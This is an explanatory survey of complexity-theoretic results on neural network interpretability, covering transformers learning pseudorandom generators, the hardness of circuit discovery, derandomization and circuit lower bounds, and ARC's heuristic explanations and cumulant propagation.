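With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a first number of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate, although the sequence looks irregular. In binary, the last bit repeats every 2 steps, the last two bits every 4 and the last three every 8.

Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the models on values of a and c that had not appeared in training. The easier task used the same m throughout, while the harder one also used a new m, which the model had to work out from the sequence.

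In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied permuted congruential generators, which are much harder to predict. These run the same rule on a hidden number, scramble its bits with shifts, XORs and rotations, and output only some of them. The popular software library NumPy uses one by default.

| | Linear generators (Tao and colleagues) | Permuted generators (Tao and Barkeshli) |
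|---|---|---|
| Largest m | 2^32 if m is fixed, 2^16 if m is new | 2^22 |
| Numbers the model must see first | Grows roughly as m^(1/4) | About half of √m |
| Models | One layer is enough for m = 2,048, new values of m need at least three | Mostly four layers, up to about 50 million parameters |
| What the researchers found inside | An algorithm that works digit by digit | Groups of numbers with similar patterns of zeros |
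| What they could not explain | How the model gets the higher digits when m is new | Most of the computation |

When m is fixed at 2,048 (2^11), the model uses the repeating bits. Its internal representations group numbers by whether they are odd or even, then by their remainder modulo 4, and so on. To predict the next number, the model attends mainly to the number 2^k positions back in the sequence, where 2^k is the largest power of two available. That number's last k bits match those of the current number, so the model can use them to get the last k bits of the next one. Accuracy therefore jumps each time the sequence length reaches a power of two.

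Tao and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention to all but the most strongly attended position. The model still got the low bits right but not the higher ones, which depend on weaker attention to several other positions.

When m is new, the model needs more mechanisms. Separate attention units, called heads, handle different prime factors. After the researchers removed the head that tracked remainders modulo 14, the model could no longer predict digits in base 7, but it still predicted digits in bases 2 and 3 better than chance. Another head estimated m from the largest number so far. For a sequence with m = 2,048, the researchers replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with m = 1,024, and the model then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

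These mechanisms are fairly clean, even though nobody designed the models to be readable. Training found something close to what a number theorist might suggest, when it could have produced something much messier. But the researchers knew the formula behind the data, so they knew what to look for, and they still couldn't explain part of the mechanism.

The permuted generators were harder to learn and to explain. At m = 2^20, a model trained from random weights had reached only 4% accuracy on the 640th number after 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when Tao and Barkeshli started from a model that had already learned a smaller m, and mixing in some easier sequences helped further. Inside a model for 8-bit outputs, they found that numbers that are rotations of each other, such as 01011111 and 10111110, have similar representations, which makes sense because the generator rotates its output. This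 similarity doesn't explain how the model predicts the next number, and Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account to future work.

NumPy's generator has m = 2^128. If the trend in the table continued, a transformer would need about 2^63 numbers, or 9 × 10^18, to predict the next one reliably. A specialised attack from 2020 needs only 64 outputs, although it assumes that the attacker knows a and m, and it can take 20,000 hours of processor time. So, as with parity, a purpose-built algorithm can find structure that training, as far as anyone has tested, can't.

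None of these generators is cryptographically pseudorandom. A tester could recognise the linear ones at once from the alternating last bit, at least when m is a power of two. The experiments therefore don't directly test the argument that training can't find cryptographic functions, though they are consistent with it. They are more relevant to the second of ARC's bets. When the researchers moved from linear to permuted generators, they could still train a network to find the structure by using more data and starting with easier examples. But they could explain only how the network represents its inputs, whereas they had explained most of the algorithm for the linear generators.

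## What do hardness results for circuit discovery add?

The arguments from natural proofs and obfuscation apply to interpretability only through an analogy or a special construction. Other researchers have defined interpretability tasks as computational problems and worked out how hard those problems are. Their theorems are hardness results rather than barriers, so they apply directly to the tasks.

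### Explaining decisions by inputs

This work began with questions about inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared types of model by how hard their decisions are to explain. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output regardless of the other inputs.

A neuron with weights 4, 2 and 1 that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 6 will fire on the input 111. We can find the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees this output, by adding the weights from largest to smallest until they reach 6. This takes the first two inputs. A similar sorting method works for any single neuron. For networks with several layers, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Even checking a proposed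 reason is hard, because it requires showing that no setting of the other inputs changes the output.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared explanations of one decision with explanations that hold for every input. They call a model more locally interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if the local version is strictly easier to compute. Single neurons are more locally interpretable in this sense. In the example, the third input has weight 1, so it can affect the output only if some of the other weights, 4 and 2, add up to exactly 5. They can't, so the first two inputs always determine the output. With many large weights, checking whether some of them add up to an exact total is the NP-complete Subset Sum problem.

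For neural networks, Bassan and his colleagues found the reverse. A set of input positions determines the output in every case only if it includes every position that ever matters. So there is only one smallest set, and one can find it by testing each position separately. This makes the global problem coNP-complete, which is presumably easier than the local one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) found a similar contrast between models that combine several simpler ones: combinations of a few decision trees can be explained efficiently, but combinations of a few linear models can't, if P ≠ NP.

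### Looking for circuits inside the network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study a network's internal parts rather than its inputs. Their networks are multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. A circuit is a subset of the neurons, and it is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero. A local circuit must do this for one given input or a finite list of inputs, and a global circuit must do it for all possible inputs. A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient, though the network may contain other sufficient circuits with fewer neurons.

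| Task | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the sufficient circuits with at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
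| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

(#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.)

The global version of the first task is harder because it requires finding a circuit that gives the right output on every input, which combines a search with a check over all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on test data but not elsewhere. Global explanations are not harder in general, since Bassan, Amir and Katz found that for sufficient reasons in neural networks the global version is easier than the local one.

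Adolfi and colleagues see a practical advantage in the local version being NP-complete, because it can be efficiently converted into a satisfiability problem, for which good software exists. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) likewise treats NP-complete problems in general as a starting point for trying other approaches rather than a reason to give up.

### A query on ten neurons

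One of the hard problems used to prove these results is Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other. The following simple construction encodes it in a network.

Suppose there are four points A, B, C and D, with connections AB, AC, BC and CD, and k is 3. The corresponding network has one input neuron; a neuron for each point, which copies the input; a neuron for each connection, which fires when the neurons for both of its points fire; and an output neuron, which fires when at least three connection neurons fire. When the input is 1, all ten neurons fire.

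A sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. The circuit needs the input, the output and three connections, which leaves room for only three points, and three connections among three points form a triangle. Here the circuit consists of the input, the output, A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. If the graph's four connections formed a square instead, the smallest sufficient circuit would have nine neurons. For a clique of k points, all connected to each other, the size limit is 2 + k + k(k−1)/2, so a fast method for finding circuits would also find cliques quickly.

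The same network shows why simple architectures don't make circuits easy to find. It has one input, one output, two hidden layers and connection weights of 1 for every graph, and only its width has to grow. The size of the circuit depends only on k, so small circuits can be hard to find too.

In parameterized complexity, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where k is a quantity that stays small in practice, n is the size of the input and c doesn't depend on k. Even for circuits of only ten neurons in a network of 10,000, trying every circuit would mean testing about 3 × 10^33 sets. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient circuit isn't fixed-parameter tractable, even if the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights, the biases and the size of the circuit are all small. They make the field's usual assumption that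 the classes FPT and W[1] differ.

That assumption follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the hypothesis's refutation removes an important argument for it, though the assumption could still be true. Results that assume the hypothesis directly now rely on a false premise. These include *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which appeared three months before the refutation. The refutation does not affect the NP-hardness results for circuit discovery.

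### How much approximation is ruled out?

Adolfi and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that several kinds of efficient approximation are impossible for the hard tasks. No efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any chosen percentage of its size.

This still allows an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, three times the minimum size. In the clique networks, a simple algorithm does this by removing neurons one at a time for as long as the output stays the same. If the output neuron needs m connections, the remaining circuit has exactly m connections and at most 2m points, which is less than three times the minimum. Finding a circuit in these networks is therefore hard only if it must be close to the smallest possible.

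The results on probabilistic algorithms are also limited in scope. One of them excludes efficient algorithms that are right "in all but a small number of cases", where "small" means polynomial in the length of the input. There are about 10^301 possible inputs of 1,000 bits, so an algorithm that failed on one in a billion of them would make around 10^292 errors. The theorem doesn't exclude such an algorithm.

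### Settling for one breaking point

A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, which is a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The circuit may also contain any number of useless neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the local version, based on binary search:

1. List the neurons in any order. Removing none of them leaves the output unchanged. Removing all of them changes it, except in trivial cases.
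2. Remove the first half of the list and run the network. If the output changes, too many neurons are gone, so try removing fewer. If it stays the same, try removing more.
3. Keep halving the range until removing the first i neurons leaves the output unchanged but removing the first i + 1 changes it. The circuit without the first i neurons is quasi-minimal, and neuron i + 1 is its breaking point.

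For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs. In the ten-neuron example, suppose the list starts with CD, AB, A and B. Removing the first four neurons changes the output, as does removing the first two, but removing only CD doesn't. The search therefore returns the other nine neurons, with AB as the breaking point. These nine still include D, although it is useless without CD.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of practical methods. A widely used algorithm by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the NP-hard tasks in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing but contain superfluous parts and fail on other inputs.

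### Stronger guarantees for small trained networks

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that testing every neuron separately isn't enough to rule out a smaller circuit either. In their example, a circuit XORs six components, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2 and 0, so its output is always x2. The first three components also give x2, and removing any one of them breaks this. But the two copies of x1 cancel, so the first component alone is enough.

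This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Removing components one at a time then always ends in a minimal circuit. They prove that monotonicity holds for some tests, roughly those that require the circuit to match the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, even when the activations of the omitted components vary over a suitably large range.

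Monotonicity also makes the smallest circuit easier to search for. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. In the clique example, A, B and C are each a blocking set alone. Any pair of connections is also a blocking set, and so is D together with any one of AB, AC and BC. Choosing A, B, C and the three connections between them covers all of these sets, and adding the input and output gives the eight-neuron circuit. The covering problem is NP-complete, but existing software often solves it quickly.

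Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on small image classifiers. They removed components one at a time, and after each removal they checked the circuit either on sampled inputs or with software that proves agreement over a whole region around those inputs.

| Network trained on | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
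|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs hold throughout the region. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, and the search procedure was the same. So in these networks the sampled circuits failed because the test was too weak, not because good small circuits were too hard to find. An additional search for blocking sets of up to three components sometimes confirmed that a circuit was the smallest possible.

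Part of the difficulty now lies in producing the proofs, which took thousands of times as long as sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle the largest models. Their guarantees also cover only regions around chosen inputs.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a truth table

The minimum circuit size problem looks similar to circuit discovery. The task is to decide, given a truth table and a number s, whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the table.

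The minimum circuit size problem is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. Jackman's *XOR-SE in PTIME* (2026) still listed this as a major open question in March, and it isn't among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of work by an OpenAI model up to October. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* shows that SAT reduces to a version of the problem in which circuits can also query a random function. Ilango considers this the strongest evidence so far that the original problem is NP-complete. A variant defined in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), in which only some rows of the truth table are given, is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

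An efficient algorithm for computing circuit complexity is unlikely to exist. Murray and Williams (2017) note in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that such an algorithm would supply a natural property, which would mean there are no pseudorandom functions.

Circuit discovery was easier to prove hard than finding the smallest circuit for a truth table, because the person constructing the hard case can choose the network's wiring. In the ten-neuron network, the wiring encodes the graph, but the function only copies its one input bit to the output. Its truth table has two rows, and the smallest circuit for it is a wire. A truth table doesn't record wiring, so a graph can't be encoded in it this way. Adolfi and colleagues consider results on truth tables too general, at present, to apply to interpretability.

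### Who needs the smallest circuit?

Much of the hardness comes from requiring the circuit to be small. Without a size limit, finding a sufficient circuit is trivial, even globally, because the whole network always qualifies. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle doesn't require an explanation to be smaller than the network or to agree with it exactly on every input.

An explanation of that kind doesn't have to be a set of neurons either. In the two-input version of ARC's example, "x AND y" OR "(NOT x) OR (NOT y)", setting any gate's output to zero changes the result for some input. The smallest sufficient circuit is therefore the entire circuit, and finding it explains nothing. De Morgan's laws explain the behaviour completely, but they do so by describing a relation between the two halves, and no choice of gates expresses that relation. So the hardness of finding circuits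 doesn't imply that ARC's explanations are hard to find, although they could be for other reasons.

Hardness results matter more to researchers who want readable circuits, because a circuit with thousands of superfluous parts is hard to read. But these researchers rarely need the smallest circuit. They also want more than a sufficient circuit guarantees, since it only has to match the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations closely. A sufficient circuit may not meet this requirement, because setting the other neurons to zero may completely change what the remaining ones do.

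All these theorems concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out how little anyone knows about the structure of trained networks. They accept that training might produce networks in which circuits are easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since a weak test can produce the same failures even in a network where circuits are easy to find. This happened in Hadad and colleagues' experiments, though their networks were far smaller than a language model.

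No published work appears to prove that circuit discovery is hard on average for trained networks or any realistic distribution of networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, but they limit this to networks that generalise to new data, and nothing suggests that the clique networks resemble those. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) makes a similar point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if existing solvers and neural networks handle all the problems people care about.

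## Would proving an explanation method correct run into the barriers?

Most of the arguments so far have been about algorithms, but barrier results restrict proofs. An explanation method might work on every network even if nobody can prove that it does. One way to judge how hard such a proof would be is to ask what else it would establish. Proving that a method correctly estimates how often a network misbehaves could settle questions that have been open for decades, but only under conditions that ARC's conjectures mostly leave out.

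### Estimating how often a circuit outputs 1

The basic task is to estimate, to within 1/10, the fraction of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1. With 1,000 random samples, the chance of a larger error is at most about four in a billion. But no known deterministic algorithm achieves this accuracy in polynomial time for every circuit.

Such an algorithm would remove the need for randomness in many other algorithms. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly at least two thirds of the time, whatever the question. For a fixed question, the randomised algorithm's answer depends only on its coin tosses, so it can be written as a circuit whose inputs are those tosses. This circuit outputs 1 on at least two thirds of its inputs if the right answer is yes, and on at most one third if it is no. Estimating that fraction to within 1/10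 is enough to tell whether the answer is yes or no, so P would equal BPP.

Most complexity theorists expect that P equals BPP. In 1997 Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that it does if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of size 2^(cn) for some c > 0. They use the hard problem to generate a short list of inputs on which every circuit of a given size has nearly the same average output as it has over all inputs. So a good deterministic estimator probably exists, even without advice, but proving that it works is hard.

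Such proofs exist for weaker kinds of computation. A randomised algorithm with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many memory states, so a deterministic algorithm can track the probability of each state from one step to the next. This takes polynomial time but a lot of memory. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a full derandomization of logarithmic space among the results that OpenAI released in October, so the memory can stay logarithmic too. A general circuit has far too many possible states to track the probability of each one.

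### From an estimator to a lower bound

Suppose a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm V receives a circuit and an advice string π, and either gives an estimate or refuses. For every circuit, some π of polynomial length leads to an estimate, and no π ever leads to an estimate that is off by more than 1/10. A 2002 theorem by Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson then implies that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, is not contained in P/poly. The proof is by contradiction:

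1. Assume that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. Impagliazzo and his colleagues proved that every "yes" answer to such a problem then has a short certificate that a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time.
2. For a given question and certificate, the checker is a circuit whose inputs are its coin tosses. Add advice π for this circuit to the certificate, and accept if V's estimate is above one half.
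3. The new checker is deterministic. Since no π can mislead V, it never accepts a certificate that the old checker would usually reject. Every problem in NEXP is therefore in NP.
4. This is false, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in NEXP need more than polynomial time even with certificates.

In 2010 Ryan Williams showed that V can be extremely slow. For polynomial-size circuits with n inputs, V only has to be faster than the 2^n steps of trying every input by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial.

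His argument starts from a problem whose certificates take 2^n steps to check. One can write each instance as a 3-SAT formula with slightly more than 2^n constraints, and a small circuit can produce any constraint from its number. A lemma from the 2002 paper shows that if NEXP were contained in P/poly, every satisfiable formula of this kind would have a solution that another small circuit, W, can produce bit by bit. A checker could then guess W and combine the two circuits into one that takes a constraint's number and outputs 1 if W's solution violates it. Any method that determined whether this circuit ever outputs 1, noticeably faster than trying every number, would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. Williams encodes the problem so that any wrong solution violates a large share of the constraints, which makes a rough estimate of how often the circuit outputs 1 sufficient.

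A lower bound against P/poly covers every small circuit, and so every possible setting of a network's weights. Computational Complexity makes the same point about P ≠ NP and cites the unexplained power of neural networks as an example of how little anyone understands computation.

Aaronson and Wigderson showed that techniques that algebrize cannot prove that NEXP is not contained in P/poly. The derivation above appears to use only such techniques, so the proof that V works would have to use one that does not algebrize. The natural proofs barrier is less of an obstacle. The derivation gets its contradiction from the time hierarchy theorem, whose proof uses diagonalization, which builds a problem that every fast algorithm gets wrong on at least one input. Diagonalization doesn't produce a test that many random functions pass, so the lower bound need not involve a natural property.

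### Lower bounds that came from algorithms

Williams used this route for his lower bound against constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number, a class called ACC0. He needed a fast way to find out whether such a circuit ever outputs 1:

1. Choose a small number k of the n inputs. Make 2^k copies of the circuit, one for each setting of those inputs, and join them with an OR gate. The new circuit has only n − k inputs, and it outputs 1 somewhere exactly when the original does.
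2. Rewrite the new circuit in a form that Andrew Yao, Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui had discovered. It counts how many of a list of small AND gates output 1, then looks up the answer for that count in a table.
3. Evaluate this form on all 2^(n−k) inputs together. Sharing the work between inputs reduces the cost to a polynomial number of steps per input, so the method is faster than exhaustive search by a factor of nearly 2^k.

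The second step rewrites the circuit's gates, so it works only for someone who can read the circuit. The proof holds whether or not the natural proofs barrier covers ACC0, which is uncertain because nobody knows whether ACC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions.

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are another example. Anthropic describes its 3-SAT algorithm as deterministic and able to count solutions. A circuit with n inputs and 10n gates can be converted into a 3-SAT formula with about 11n variables, which has one solution for each input on which the circuit outputs 1. The algorithm can therefore compute the exact fraction of such inputs for every circuit of linear size, in time 2^o(n) and without advice.

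In 2015 Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola refined Williams's method to cover this case. They showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, then for every constant c, some problem in E^NP needs circuits with more than cn gates. (E^NP contains the problems solvable in time 2^O(n) by an algorithm that can look up answers to NP problems.) The hypothesis is false, so this lower bound now holds without any assumption, although this conclusion is reconstructed from the two results. The new algorithms don't separate NEXP from P/poly, because for a circuit with n² gates they are slower than trying all 2^n inputs.

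### What would ARC's conjectures imply?

The matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that an estimator that uses a network's structure can do as well as sampling, does not have the form of V. The following comparison is a reconstruction. The third step of the derivation fails because ARC's estimator G may rely on an advice string π that it can't check. A false π could make G give a high estimate for a circuit that usually outputs 0, so the new checker would accept false certificates.

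More generally, the main version is unlikely to yield a lower bound. Sampling meets that version's limits on time and error, so a proof that some algorithm meets them can't settle an open problem. Any lower bound would have to come from the informal requirement that G be mechanistic.

Even ARC's version with verifiable advice is weaker than V, because an explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose a circuit ends in an OR gate but never outputs 1, for some subtle reason. Advice that mentions only the OR gate is true, and a mechanistic estimator given it should answer three quarters. V would have to reject this advice. So for the lower bound, the estimator must check both that an explanation is accurate and that it leaves out nothing important.

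What the principle implies depends on whether G may use randomness. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) roughly tests whether an estimator is mechanistic by asking whether it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says this test is not entirely correct. ARC's Mike Winer allows an estimator to choose at random what to examine. If G had to be deterministic, and one algorithm had to work for all input lengths, the principle would imply that BPP differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Whether they differ is another long-standing open problem.

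To see why, take a "network" that runs a randomised algorithm, with the question as the context c and the coin tosses as the input x. It has no parameters, so there is no room for useful advice. The principle limits only the average squared error over all questions, but it applies however small the tolerance ε is. There are 1,048,576 questions of 20 bits. If G has time for 25 runs per question, about 26 million in all, the squared errors of all the questions add up to at most 1/100, so no single estimate is off by more than 1/10.

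G could answer any ℓ-bit question in roughly 2^ℓ runs, however many coins the algorithm tosses. Every problem in BPP would therefore be solvable deterministically in time 2^ℓ times a polynomial. Some problems in EXP take much longer, so they would lie outside BPP. The argument fails if G may toss coins, because G could then answer any one question by random sampling in 1,000 runs, which would imply nothing about deterministic algorithms.

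These implications suggest that some versions of the conjectures would be very hard to prove. They are not evidence that the conjectures are false, since complexity theorists generally believe that BPP differs from EXP and that NEXP is not contained in P/poly.

### VP, VNP and exact averages

The two proofs from November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP show that a problem of this kind can be solved suddenly. They also bear directly on averages. VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree, and small circuits of additions and multiplications that compute them. A polynomial in VNP is the sum of a VP polynomial's values over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables.

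Dividing that sum by the number of settings gives the polynomial's average. So if VP ≠ VNP, there is no general way to turn a small algebraic circuit into another small circuit that computes the first one's exact average over some of its inputs. This application to explanations is a reconstruction, and it doesn't cover approximate averages, which are all that ARC needs.

According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a tool first developed to study matrix multiplication. The proof uses a rank argument for one case and diagonalization for the other.

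A small example shows how rank arguments relate to natural proofs. The product (x1 + 2x2)(3y1 + y2) expands to 3x1y1 + x1y2 + 6x2y1 + 2x2y2. Its coefficients form a two-by-two matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), whose determinant is 3·2 − 1·6 = 0. The determinant is zero for every product of a weighted sum of x1 and x2 with a weighted sum of y1 and y2. For x1y1 + x2y2 it is 1, so that polynomial can't be such a product. The determinant is easy to compute, zero for all the easy polynomials (these products) and nonzero for nearly all others, so it meets algebraic versions of the three conditions on a natural property.

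If algebraic pseudorandom functions exist, no test like this can separate all of VP from typical polynomials. Diagonalization needs no such test, and Aaronson thinks diagonalization is what should let the proofs evade the natural proofs barrier. He says there is probably also an explanation of how they evade an algebraic version of relativization, but he can't give it yet. The proofs are compatible with the algebraic natural proofs barrier and don't show whether its assumption is true.

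The 2026 lower bound for the permanent removes one obstacle to proving that an algorithm works. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, evaluating an algebraic circuit at random points reliably tests whether it computes the zero polynomial. In 2004 Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed that an efficient deterministic test would imply that NEXP is not contained in P/poly, or that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits, or both. The second statement is now a theorem, so their result no longer implies that proving such a test correct would settle an open problem. Their paper also constructs a deterministic test from the hardness of the permanent. Combined with the 2026 lower bound, this construction should give a test that runs in subexponential time for circuits of polynomial degree.

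However, Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. Computational Complexity notes that VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply its closest Boolean counterpart, that circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that any implications for P versus NP remain open.

If a theorem would separate NEXP from P/poly, that used to be a good reason to think it was out of reach. That reason is weaker now that AI systems prove major results so often, but according to Computational Complexity, the model behind OpenAI's October collection solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

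### Proofs about one network

A researcher can avoid these consequences by proving something about one network instead of all networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, then used 102 computer-assisted strategies to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

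The main models take four integers from 0 to 63 as input, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A brute-force proof runs the model on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. At the other extreme, a very short proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A proof that is shorter than brute force and gives a bound above 0% has to use how the model works internally. The model's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most.

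One proof uses this mechanism to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, but the proven accuracy is lower because the proof assumes the worst case for the inputs it skips. Even shorter proofs also simplify the weights. They replace the matrix that determines how strongly the model attends to each number with a close approximation, in which a single direction represents size, and bound the error.

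Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gives a tighter bound. They identify the leftovers as the main difficulty. Suppose a score contains 10,000 unrelated leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for a total of 100, and this gap can grow with each further layer. Checking how the terms cancel would give a better bound but a longer proof, and there may be no pattern that allows a shorter check.

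### Why ARC gives up proof

ARC supported the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained. For example, a proof about a neuron that detects curves would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels its signal. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

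Proving that there is no structure is hard in mathematics generally. ARC gives the example of a gas diffusing across a room. A proof seems out of reach, but a simple argument that treats the parts of the gas as random gives a convincing answer. ARC's heuristic explanations are arguments of this kind.

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote such an explanation for the model that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the explanation's estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

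Without proofs, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its proposal, surprise accounting, replaces the length of a proof with the number of bits needed to specify the explanation, and the tightness of the bound with the number of bits of surprise that remain. For the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE, the totals are:

| What the explanation mentions | Bits for the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
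|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| That the bottom half negates the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so the 256 TRUE outputs take one bit each. The OR gate raises the probability of TRUE to three quarters, which makes each TRUE output less surprising. The 23 bits in the last row consist of one for the final gate, 15 for matching pairs of places where a NOT gate could be, and 7 for matching pairs of AND and OR gates. The total measures how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, but a low total doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing.

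The risk of relying on a heuristic argument instead of a proof is clearest for rare catastrophes, such as one that requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. If nobody has pointed out a connection between the conditions, a heuristic argument gives the catastrophe a probability of 10^-18. A proof that uses only the three probabilities can't give an upper bound below one in a million, since the conditions might always occur together. If they have a hidden common cause, the heuristic estimate can be too low by a factor of a trillion, while the proven bound still holds.

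The Alignment Research Center expects to recover some of this assurance from its "train and explain" conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation alongside the network. A solution would guarantee accuracy on average over the random choices made in training, even though nobody checks the explanation. But the guarantee covers only networks drawn by the training procedure it describes. A developer who trains 1,000 networks and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk is likely to pick one whose risk was underestimated. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to treat this selection as part of training, so that the explanation accounts for it.

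## What has stopped attempts to explain real networks?

The barriers predict that explanation will fail when a short secret determines everything a network does and no efficient method can find that secret. In practice, researchers have got stuck long before reaching such cases, on random networks with nothing hidden in them and on trained networks with a few hundred weights.

### The average output of a random network

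Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input. Their networks have n neurons in every layer and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of the neurons' joint distribution from layer to layer.

The description is a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from one.

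1. Choose the highest order K to track. For the inputs, every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each layer of weights, update the cumulants with the standard rules for sums. A neuron's average input, for example, is the weighted sum of the averages in the previous layer.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials, drop the terms that should be small, and calculate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs.
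4. After the last layer, return the first-order cumulants as the estimate.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer has two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Its weighted sum is Gaussian with average 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After the ReLU, the average is about 0.40 and the variance about 0.34. The output is 0 half the time, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. But a neuron in the next layer of a wide network adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many weakly related terms is nearly Gaussian, so the higher cumulants matter less as the network gets wider.

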